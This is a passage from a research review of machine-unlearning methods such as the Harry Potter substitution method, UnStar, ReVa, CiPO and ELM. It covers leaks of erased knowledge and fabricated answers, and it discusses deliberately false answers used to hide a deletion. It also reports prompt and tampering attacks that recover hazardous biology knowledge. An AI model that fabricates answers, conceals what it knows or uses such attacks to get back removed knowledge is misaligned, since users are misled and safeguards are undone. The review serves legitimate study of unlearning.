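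The unlearned model's responses about "Mudblood" varied with the prompt. It supplied the word when Eldan and Russinovich gave it the definition. But when Shostack gave it the word and asked for the definition, it once described a creature with powers of light and dark magic, and another time a low-level player in a video game. It gave a roughly correct definition only when the prompt already called the word a slur, and he excluded that answer because the prompt could have suggested it. This is only one word, but it fits the pattern Yamashita and colleagues measured.

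The Harry Potter method also ignores repeats of a name during training, which could make such leaks more likely.

Standard tests now include questions of this kind. *GONE* (2026) generates them automatically, requiring that the erased name be the answer and not appear in the question. UGBench also includes them. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, all 13 existing methods scored between 82 and 97 on reversed questions, compared with 50 for a model that had never trained on the facts to be forgotten.

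### Translations that resemble the original

Even if training covered every possible prompt, the model would still learn any content from the books that remains in its teacher's predictions. Generic translations could leave some of that content in.

Some translations in Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary preserve details from the novels. Felix Felicis, a potion that brings luck, becomes "Fortune Elixir". House-elves become "magic servants", who do the same work, and Slytherin becomes "Serpent House", which keeps its emblem. The phrase "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good" becomes a promise to cause mischief. A reader who knows the books would recognise these passages at once, and the original model might too. Its predictions for the translated text could then follow the real plot under new names.

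A user might then recover the story by swapping the names back. The researchers decided against simply swapping embeddings because of this risk.

The dictionary entries are documented, but the claim that they cause leaks is an inference. Some of the published answers are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. For example, the unlearned model calls the wizards' emergency bus the "Magic Express", which keeps the bus's role in the story. The prompt had already described a special transport for wizards, so a model that knew nothing about the books could have given the same answer.

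One prompt describes an imposing building run by goblins and asks what wizards call it. The probability of "Academy" rose from about zero in the original model to 25% over 120 training steps, while "bank" fell from 3% to about zero. The model's published answer is "the Academy of Magic". An academy is a strange thing for goblins to run, so the word probably came from "Mystic Academy", the translation of "Hogwarts". The model picked up the vocabulary of the translations but lost the building's role as a bank. It also lost part of the plot in another example, where Harry looks into a magic mirror and sees his "own soul" instead of his dead parents.

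The reinforced model gives some protection because it lowers the score of words that depend on the books, even when the translated text suggests them. Kumari and colleagues guarded against memorised images more directly, by testing their paraphrases and rejecting those that reproduced the image too often. Eldan and Russinovich don't describe a similar check on their translations. A researcher could add one by prompting the original model to name the book a translated passage comes from, and revising the dictionary until it no longer identifies the book correctly. To test whether close translations cause leaks, one could train two models with different dictionaries, one that translates Felix Felicis as a lucky potion and one that translates it as an ordinary drink.

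### Were the leaks only encyclopedia knowledge?

Eldan and Russinovich reply that all the leaks they found are Wikipedia-level knowledge, and that none would require reading the books. They suspect the leaks come from gaps in the training text, which didn't cover the merchandise or the theme park.

This explanation fits poorly with their own two examples, because "Hogwarts" and "Mudblood" are both words from the novels. Roughly a third of the training text was synthetic writing about the books, including encyclopedia-style entries, so it did cover this level of knowledge. Lynch and colleagues also found that the model had become less familiar with the production of the films, so the unlearning affected at least some material outside the novels. The training text probably lacked the form of the questions more than their subject.

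The claim about Wikipedia is harder to test. Aragog, "Accio" and Hedwig are more specific than "Hogwarts", but encyclopedias and fan sites also describe them. For a series this famous, almost any short fact is available outside the novels. The ten passages that the model continued closely are the strongest evidence against the claim, because continuing a scene takes more detailed knowledge than naming Aragog. Without a comparison model, however, this evidence is not conclusive.

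Even if the reply is correct, it supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract. A publisher that mainly wants to stop a model from reciting its novels might accept leaks at this level, but someone who wants a model to forget a private person could not, because the facts they want removed may be the kind found in an encyclopedia entry.

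## When the substitute makes the model state falsehoods

After unlearning, Eldan and Russinovich's model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by calling him "a British actor, writer, and director". This is a fabrication, but a reader who had never heard of the books would have no reason to doubt it. Nothing in the answer comes from the novels, so it doesn't look like a leak.

Unlearning Harry Potter also led the model to make false statements about real people and works outside the unlearning target. When a prompt listed Snape among the characters in Harry Potter, the model described him as a character from the 1990s sitcom *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. It credited the imaginary "Harry Hex" series to Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist.

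### How a wizard becomes an actor

In training, the model reads the original passage but learns to predict what the original model would have written about someone called Jon. Some of the training text was encyclopedia-style entries about the books, which probably included sentences beginning "Harry Potter is a". If an ordinary name replaced "Harry Potter", the original model would often continue with a nationality or an occupation, as encyclopedia entries about real people do. The reinforced model probably pushes the labels in the same direction, because extra training on the books makes words such as "fictional" and "wizard" more likely, and the method therefore penalises them.

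Training only has to change the first word or two. Once the model has written "Harry Potter is a British", it draws on its general knowledge of such sentences to add an occupation, such as "actor", even if no label described him as one.

This explanation is an inference from the algorithm. The answer could instead be a distorted memory of Daniel Radcliffe, the British actor who played Harry in the films. Asking the original model the same question about several ordinary names would help separate the two explanations. If it often described people with those names as British actors, the substitute would be the more likely source.

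### Does Llama 2 invent answers anyway?

In an article on Microsoft's website, Eldan and Russinovich argue that the fabrication is "an inherent trait" of Llama 2 and not a by-product of unlearning. They write that the model often generates made-up answers about generic or fictional entities rather than responses admitting unfamiliarity. They give no figures and leave the problem to future work.

Other models also state falsehoods. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests code-writing models with requests they can't correctly fulfil, including some that involve plausible but nonexistent entities. Confident fabrication accounted for 66% of all hallucinations and was the most common kind for every model. Some responses included a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the latest frontier models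 invented software package names as often as models had in the first large study of the problem.

Before unlearning, Llama 2 may well have had a habit of guessing, but it also correctly identified Harry Potter as the main character of J.K. Rowling's novels, so unlearning caused this particular falsehood. The defence is more persuasive as the claim that the unlearned model makes up answers about Harry Potter no more often than the original does about any unfamiliar name. Testing this would require three measurements.

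| | Questions about Harry Potter | The same questions about made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | Mostly correct answers | Fabrication rate A |
| Unlearned model | Fabrication rate B | Fabrication rate C |

If the defence is right, B should be about equal to A. If B is higher, the training has added fabrications about Harry Potter. If C is higher than A, the training has made the model more likely to invent answers about unfamiliar names in general. Both models are public, so anyone could check this.

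The test would have to distinguish several kinds of wrong answer. Liu and colleagues measure how well a model avoids fabrication by how often it indicates that the information is unavailable. They note that any other answer could be a fabrication or a leak. Shah and colleagues separate correct recall from plausible but false content, but their third category combines unrelated fabrications with incoherent text. Incoherent text should have its own category, because it is much less likely to mislead anyone.

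Liu and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the defence. They applied their improved method to the same Llama 2 chat model with different numbers of replacement names, and averaging over more names reduced fabrication. The original model's habits can't explain this difference, because every version started from the same model.

### Training on wrong answers deliberately

Fabrication is a side effect of the Harry Potter method, but some later methods train on false answers deliberately. Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli (2024), in *UnStar*, do this in four steps:

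1. The original model writes paraphrases of a question and a list of wrong answers.
2. A filter discards paraphrases that have changed the subject and wrong answers that are too close to the right one. For example, it flags "No, Varchi was from Italy" as a reply to a question about whether Benedetto Varchi was Italian.
3. If the model still answers a paraphrase correctly, it writes a justification for one of the wrong answers. The prompt tells it to make the reasoning "sound convincing".
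4. The model trains on the question, the wrong answer and the justification.

In the paper's main example, the wrong answer to where Harry studied is Ilvermorny, with the justification that it is the premier wizarding school in North America. But Ilvermorny is also a school in Rowling's wizarding world, so the false answer still reveals knowledge of that world. It would be a poor substitute if a publisher wanted the model to forget all of it.

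Sinha and colleagues have the narrower aim of removing only the link between Harry and Hogwarts, so other facts about the wizarding world count as neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. Their unlearned model still correctly describes Harry as a fictional character and names Ron and Hermione as his best friends.

In the experiment, the wrong answers were mostly generic names, and they changed with the wording of the question. The model placed Harry at Arcane University when asked about his "magical institution", at Mystic School when asked where he learns magic, and at the Enchanted Academy when asked where he receives his education "as a student". In at least one prompt, the model still linked Harry to Hogwarts. It answered "Hogwarts" when asked to complete a sentence about Harry walking towards the great hall with his scar burning.

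Sinha and colleagues also tested *UnStar* on Liu and colleagues' questions about real people. It scored 83 for avoiding hallucination, on a scale where the best method gets 100. The score measures how often a model declines to answer, so this result is surprising for a method that trains on wrong answers. Gradient ascent got 100, although its responses scored zero for quality.

*MEOW* (2024) trains the model on several false versions of each fact. The idea, borrowed from a theory that too much information impairs human judgement, is that contradictory versions will make the model less certain and weaken its memory of the original fact.

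Contradictions can also damage other knowledge, according to Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They compared methods on a benchmark of 200 real public figures, using a measure called retain cost:

retain cost = fall in accuracy on knowledge to keep / fall in accuracy on knowledge to forget

A ratio of 0.5 means the model lost half a percentage point of accuracy on knowledge it should keep for every point it lost on the erased people.

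| Method | What the model learns to output | Cost, Llama 3 8B | Cost, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Nothing specified | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | Nothing specified | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | Refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Preference training | Refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Preference training | False answers | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| AltPO | False answers | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary training | False answers | 1.30 | 1.60 |

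The two rows for preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, are the most informative because they differ mainly in the favored answer. When that answer was false instead of a refusal, collateral damage was more than 50% higher on both models. Ordinary training on false answers did even worse, damaging the knowledge the model should keep more than the knowledge it should forget.

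Contradictions among the false answers may explain part of the damage. One training passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Passages can also conflict indirectly, such as when separate changes to his father and grandfather produce an impossible family tree. When the researchers compared the weight changes from different passages, the changes went in opposing directions for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, compared with nearly half the pairs of false ones. Making the false facts consistent reduced the damage but required more computation.

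Ye, Wang and colleagues also found much more hallucination on subjects unrelated to the erased people, which they call hallucination spillover. Their explanation is that a model trained to state falsehoods about one subject becomes more likely to state them about others. In the proposed test of Eldan and Russinovich's defence, spillover would make C higher than A. But it might be smaller with the Harry Potter method, because most of that method's labels are ordinary words rather than false facts.

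### What would count as honest unlearning?

*Unlearners Can Lie* proposes a definition of honest unlearning that has two parts. For knowledge the model should keep, it must remain useful and continue to express what it knows faithfully. For knowledge it should forget, it must really lose the knowledge, acknowledge that it doesn't know, and do so consistently. The paper classes a response about forgotten material as dishonest if the model does any of the following:

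- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge
- makes up an explanation or a substitute for it
- refuses or expresses uncertainty, then abandons that position when the question is reworded or followed up

The definition concerns the model's output and doesn't require intent to deceive. The Harry Potter method fails the second condition even when it works as designed, because its training labels are plausible substitutes for the truth. The paper argues that such substitutes mislead users more than an explicit statement of uncertainty would.

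This is a reasonable argument, since someone who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, while someone who reads a fluent biography may stop looking. But the researchers didn't test it. The nine methods they evaluated used refusal training, gradient ascent or randomised internal representations, not substitution. They explain that substitution methods usually depend on particular names and don't extend easily to a broad subject. All their experiments used WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge.

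### Refusals that hide knowledge or give way

*Unlearners Can Lie* shows that a model's "I don't know" answers can be superficial, although training the model to give them seems an obvious way to avoid false answers.

Refusal training can leave the knowledge in place. One model answered 71.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly before refusal training and 70.7% afterwards, where guessing would give 25%. It refused only 15% of open-ended questions of the same kind, and abandoned about two thirds of those refusals when questioned again.

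The researchers tested whether refusals would be more stable once the knowledge was gone. They first applied RMU, which makes the model's internal activity on the forgotten material resemble a random pattern, and then trained the model to refuse. When it refused a question, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as stable if the model answered "yes" or refused again.

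The table shows the results for Zephyr 7B as shares of all questions. ReVa is the paper's own method, and BLUR is another method that randomises internal representations.

| Method | Refused once | Refused twice |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

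Refusal training after RMU produced slightly more first refusals than ReVa did, but most of those refusals didn't last. ReVa kept about three quarters of its refusals after RMU and nearly all after BLUR.

The figures from this test measure how stable the model's refusals are, not how much knowledge leaks after them. A model can back down from a refusal without revealing anything, because the second question is only about whether it is sure, and after RMU it may have little knowledge left to reveal. The scoring also counts "not sure" as backing down, although a model that is unsure whether it knows something isn't quite claiming to know it.

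Multiple-choice questions can also mislead. The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and one model chose it 71.0% of the time after NPO. When they replaced that option's text with "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1% of the time. It had learned to avoid the first four positions and wasn't expressing uncertainty.

### How ReVa works

Refusal-vector alignment (ReVa) trains the model to process forgotten material the way it processes questions it can't answer. The researchers wrote 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They gave these questions to a model that had already undergone RMU, with strict instructions to admit ignorance. They then recorded the model's internal activity just before it began each answer and averaged the recordings to get a refusal vector, r.

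Training then uses the text to be forgotten and minimises

average over tokens of ‖M(t) − c·r‖²

Here M(t) is the activity at one layer when the model reads token t, and c sets the strength of the refusal vector. RMU uses the same formula with a random vector in place of r. A second, heavily weighted loss keeps the model stable on ordinary text. The method worked best at layer 18 of 32.

ReVa therefore also uses a substitute, but it is an internal state instead of a sentence. The researchers argue that ordinary refusal training links certain phrases in a question to the words "I don't know", so a differently worded question may not trigger them. ReVa is meant to produce the same state whenever the model reads about the forgotten subject. Its training takes about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training.

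On its own, the method doesn't remove the knowledge. When RMU wasn't applied first, the model refused only 2.4% of questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at its original 64.7%. When RMU was applied first, accuracy fell to 30.6%, not far above chance.

The refusals also become less frequent in longer conversations. In a separate test with reworded follow-up questions, the model treated with ReVa refused 64.0% of the time in the first round, 51.5% in the second and 25.5% in the fifth. The paper reports this test only for ReVa, so it doesn't show whether refusals would have declined faster with other methods. Even after ReVa, the model chose "I don't know" on fewer than 10% of multiple-choice questions.

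### The case for a false but fluent answer

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, point out that if a model consistently refuses questions about one person, an attacker can infer that someone removed that person's data. A reasoning model's written steps may also reveal facts about the person before the model refuses.

The researchers' own method has the model invent a different answer, then write a chain of reasoning that leads to it. Training teaches the model to prefer this version to its current answer, and each round uses fresh answers from the model to correct any new leaks. The researchers report that this removes the targeted knowledge from both the reasoning and the answer while preserving the model's ability to reason.

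A false answer hides the deletion only if users don't notice that it is false. *Unlearners Can Lie* calls this kind of concealment dishonest, so a developer who wants both secrecy and honesty has to compromise on one of them.

Substitution can also bring a model closer to one that was never trained on the data, as a single replacement name did in Liu and colleagues' test on invented authors. If a retrained model would guess, an unlearned model that guesses in the same way meets the usual definition of success.

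Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, reject this standard for uses where false answers are dangerous, such as medicine and law. They would prefer a refusal, a minimal answer or silence, even if a retrained model would have guessed. They also warn that a substitute can leak part of the truth or introduce a new falsehood. If training replaces "physicist" with "artist" in a sentence about Einstein, the model may call him a scientist or a dancer. Their own method scores lower on similarity to a retrained model than two of the methods they criticize, but their argument doesn't depend on those scores because they disagree about what unlearning should achieve.

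Fluency is a weaker argument for substitution. A readable answer is more pleasant than the gibberish that gradient ascent often produces, but users can at least tell from gibberish that something is wrong.

Substitution is easiest to defend for fiction. Many of Eldan and Russinovich's published prompts ask the model to continue a story. When their model sends Ron and Hermione to the park to play basketball, it is writing a different story, not making a false claim about the world. *Unlearners Can Lie* also accepts that varied answers can be harmless in creative tasks. But a direct question about fiction still has a true answer. When a user asks for the names of famous fictional schools, the model credits Sarah Pinborough with a series she never wrote.

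## Targets that name no substitute

Concept ablation and name replacement both require someone to choose a substitute for the model to produce, such as "cat" or "Jon". Two methods with the same lead author try to avoid that choice by computing the teacher distribution from altered predictions of the original model. One erases concepts from image generators, and the other applies a similar idea to language models.

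### Steering away from a concept in images

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the erased concept. It aims to make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with that concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(e | x)^η

Here x is a picture, e is the erased concept and η sets the strength. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to one. A diffusion model doesn't report these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate which changes would make a picture more probable. With Bayes' rule, the formula becomes a subtraction:

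teacher = Φ(∅) − η [Φ(e) − Φ(∅)]

Φ(e) is the original network's noise prediction under the erased name, and Φ(∅) is its prediction without a prompt. The bracket contains what the name adds. ESD reverses this difference, which classifier-free guidance exaggerates, so the technique is called negative guidance. Suppose the prediction for one pixel is 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 under "Van Gogh". With η at 1, the teacher's value is 0.30, as far below the unprompted prediction as "Van Gogh" was above it. (These numbers are invented.)

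With η at zero, the teacher's value would be 0.50, the same as in concept ablation with an empty prompt as the anchor. ESD's default is therefore whatever the model draws without a prompt, and η sets how far past it the training goes. Shakibania and colleagues used negative guidance in autoregressive image generators and found that a higher η generally erased more but reduced image quality. The best values were about 2 to 3 for Liquid and higher for Janus-Pro, while strong guidance badly damaged the images from a third model, EMU3-Gen.

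Erasing a concept also requires choosing which weights to change. When Gandikota and Materzyńska's team changed only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared mainly from images whose prompts named him. Changing the other layers instead also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. The team prefers to change those other layers when erasing nudity, because many prompts that produce nudity never mention it.

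The lack of a named anchor does not protect related concepts either. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) used CLIP to check how often pictures were still recognisable after ESD had erased "cat".

| Concept | Original model | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (erased) | 100% | 14% |
| Tiger | 100% | 94% |
| Lynx | 94% | 75% |
| Panther | 84% | 42% |
| House | 100% | 100% |

The damage is local, as Bui and colleagues found with named anchors. UCE, which does use an anchor, left panthers at 68%, but it also left cats at 47%, so part of its advantage came from erasing cats less thoroughly.

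### Novices and experts

For language models, Gandikota and colleagues developed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), first published in 2024 and revised in 2025. It relies on a language model's ability to classify text. Starting a prompt with "Here is a text about biology" makes a biology textbook chapter a more likely continuation and a finance article a less likely one. Bayes' rule can turn these probabilities into an estimate of how well a text fits that description.

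ELM uses two descriptions. One says that an expert in the erased subject wrote the text, and the other that a novice with no knowledge of it did. The teacher distribution for the next token w is

P_new(w) ∝ P(w) · [ P(w | novice) / P(w | expert) ]^η

The original model supplies all three probabilities, which depend on the text so far. The formula shifts probability away from tokens an expert is more likely to write and toward tokens a novice is more likely to write. The table applies it to "Harry Potter's two best friends are", using invented probabilities.

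| Next token | Original | Expert prompt | Novice prompt | Novice / expert | Teacher, η = 1 | Teacher, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| "Hermione" | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| "a" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.988 |

With η at 1, the product for "Ron" is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. The other two products are 0.304 and 0.80, and dividing all three by their sum, 1.404, gives the teacher's probabilities. With gradient ascent, lowering the probability of "Ron" can raise that of "Hermione". It doesn't here, because an expert is more likely than a novice to write either name.

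Gandikota and colleagues chose a power of 500. At that strength, a token whose ratio is 1% higher than another's gains a factor of about 145 over it, and one whose ratio is 10% higher gains a factor of more than 10²⁰. Taken literally, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio, even if that token was very unlikely to begin with. ELM trains on a whole distribution, but at this setting the distribution is close to a single label. This may be one reason the generated text is sometimes fluent without making sense, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They suggest that their change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

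The training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a few early layers. Besides the erasing loss, it includes a loss that keeps the model's predictions steady on other text. Leaving out this second loss reduced Zephyr 7B's MMLU score to 23.6, slightly worse than guessing. Smaller models also need a third loss for fluency. Without it, they answer questions about the erased subject with gibberish. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent without this third loss.

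### Three methods on Harry Potter

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with Microsoft's released Harry Potter model, which was trained on generic labels, and with RMU, which randomises internal activations. All three started from Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers expanded Lynch and colleagues' trivia questions from two choices to four, so guessing gives 25%.

| Method | Harry Potter questions | MMLU (general knowledge) |
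|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Generic labels | 58.6 | 43.1 |
| Randomised activations (RMU) | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 |

The original model scored 41.4 points above chance. Generic labels removed about a fifth of that advantage, RMU more than a third and ELM about two thirds. ELM also reduced general knowledge the least, by 1.7 points compared with 3.9 for generic labels. Its training data was 3,000 excerpts of at most 700 characters, far less text than Eldan and Russinovich used.

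The comparison has some weaknesses. ELM is the researchers' own method, and they say RMU might need a more thorough search for good settings. RMU also trained on a different copy of the novels, because it did much worse on the copy ELM used. Eldan and Russinovich chose their settings to do well on written completions, not multiple-choice questions.

The last difference matters because multiple choice tests whether a model can recognise the right answer, while open questions test whether it can produce one. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) draw this distinction in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* and find that erasure methods look much more successful on open questions. After erasure with one method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 4.8% of open ones, although guessing accounts for much of that gap. A score of 58.6 for generic labels is therefore compatible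 with the very low familiarity scores in the original paper.

### The prompts still describe a substitute

ELM has no named replacement, but someone still has to write the prompts that define ignorance. A Harry Potter novice could be someone who has never heard of him, or someone who has seen a film and knows that he is a wizard. The original model will produce different text when imitating each of them, and the erased model learns whichever version the prompt evokes. Gandikota and colleagues test different layers, adapter sizes and loss weights, but not different wordings of the novice prompt.

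Traces of that prompt seem to appear in the published answers. The answer to a question about an Epstein–Barr virus protein includes the words "does the novice writer really not know the connection". When asked about Metasploit, a tool for testing network security, the model writes as "an aspiring coder with not one single working line of code". A model that had never been trained on text about Metasploit would have no particular reason to write as a struggling beginner.

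The fluency loss adds a more obvious substitute. In its training examples, the question comes before a line saying that the concept is harmful and proposing a more fun topic. The model continues the text from that line and learns to produce the continuation. When asked about Metasploit, the trained model offers to change the subject "from this hazardous topic to a more pleasant conversation". The researchers note that developers can configure this behaviour by changing the prompt, so a developer still chooses the model's response.

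### Fluent answers can still be untrue

ELM's formula does not favour true statements over false ones. A token's ratio can rise whether the novice admits ignorance or guesses wrongly. The same answer about the Epstein–Barr virus also includes the claim that the virus has mutated into a form of "computer virus" that makes immune cells attack the body. Few readers would believe this fabrication, but it still fails the honesty criteria described earlier.

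The paper's fluency measure can't detect such errors because it uses another language model to calculate how predictable the text is, not whether it is true. On the Harry Potter prompts, ELM's text was slightly more predictable than the original model's. Repetitive text is also predictable, so more predictable text isn't always better written.

Fluency also varies between models. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) used ELM to erase Harry Potter from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the model replied "This is a classic joke!" followed by a string of punctuation marks, instead of giving a sensible answer or admitting ignorance. It still kept 99.3% of its original coherence score, because that test used ordinary tasks unrelated to the erased subject.

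### What related subjects lose

Using parts of MMLU, Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM slightly reduces accuracy on closely related subjects. Later tests with questions closer to the forgotten material found much larger losses. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested the ELM developers' released models, which were meant to forget hazardous biology. For the test, GPT-5.2 wrote 100 safe, expert-level questions on neighbouring topics, such as how proteins work and how diagnostic tests detect disease.

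| Biology questions | Llama 3 8B, before and after ELM | Zephyr 7B, before and after ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (should fall) | 69% → 33% | 66% → 27% |
| Safe and closely related | 100% → 48% | 98% → 28% |
| School and college biology | 75% → 66% | 72% → 46% |
| All of MMLU | 60% → 54% | 59% → 53% |

The MMLU score fell by only six points, which does not reflect the drop of 52 or 70 points on the nearest safe questions. Zephyr did little better than guessing on those. Only other language models checked the biology questions. There were 100 of these questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but these drops are far too large for that.

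The four alternative methods caused similar damage. On Llama, they scored between 26% and 38% on the safe questions, all below ELM. On Zephyr, three of the four scored higher than ELM, but the best of them, at 67%, had also erased much less. None of the four uses a named substitute, so the test doesn't show whether naming one would have been safer.

*RippleBench*, co-authored by Gandikota, used about 353,000 questions to measure how the damage changes with a topic's distance from the erased subject. ELM did the most damage near that subject, and the damage shrank smoothly as topics became less related. Each method's curve was nearly the same across four model families, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model.

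Losses are similar for fiction and everyday subjects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and ancient Rome, and asked open questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
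| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% |

RMU preserved similar subjects better on both models, and on Llama it also erased more. This reverses the order in the Harry Potter comparison above. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and concept, so RMU may have done worse in the earlier comparison because the search was too narrow. The two experiments also used different models and question formats, and neither is enough to rank the two methods in general.

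### An ignorant model or a model acting ignorant

If ELM teaches a model to write like a novice, the model may still have the expert's knowledge, and several tests suggest that at least some models do. When Diamant and colleagues put solved examples of safe biology questions before each new one, Zephyr's score on these questions rose from 28% to 93%. Solved questions from school and college biology also raised its score on the hazardous questions from 27% to 56%. The examples may have led the model to continue as a knowledgeable writer instead of a novice, though the researchers don't test this explanation. Llama recovered much less, reaching 39% on the hazardous questions and not improving on the safe ones.

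Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) put Hindi filler text before the questions. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from about 30% to 57.3%, while the original Zephyr scored 66.5%. The filler gave no clues to the answers, so the knowledge must have come from the model. None of the seven other methods they tested showed a comparable recovery.

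Further training can also bring the knowledge back, but how much returns varies between studies. Gandikota and colleagues retrained their model on the text it was meant to forget, and its score on hazardous biology rose only from 29.7% to 42.2%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied stronger attacks to a Llama 3 model. Before the attacks, ELM had the second-best balance of forgetting and usefulness among eight methods, but the most effective attack raised its score from 24% to 71%, close to the original model's score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained on related text after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. Accuracy returned to 85% of its original level on Gemma and 103% on Llama, so most or all of the erased knowledge had survived.
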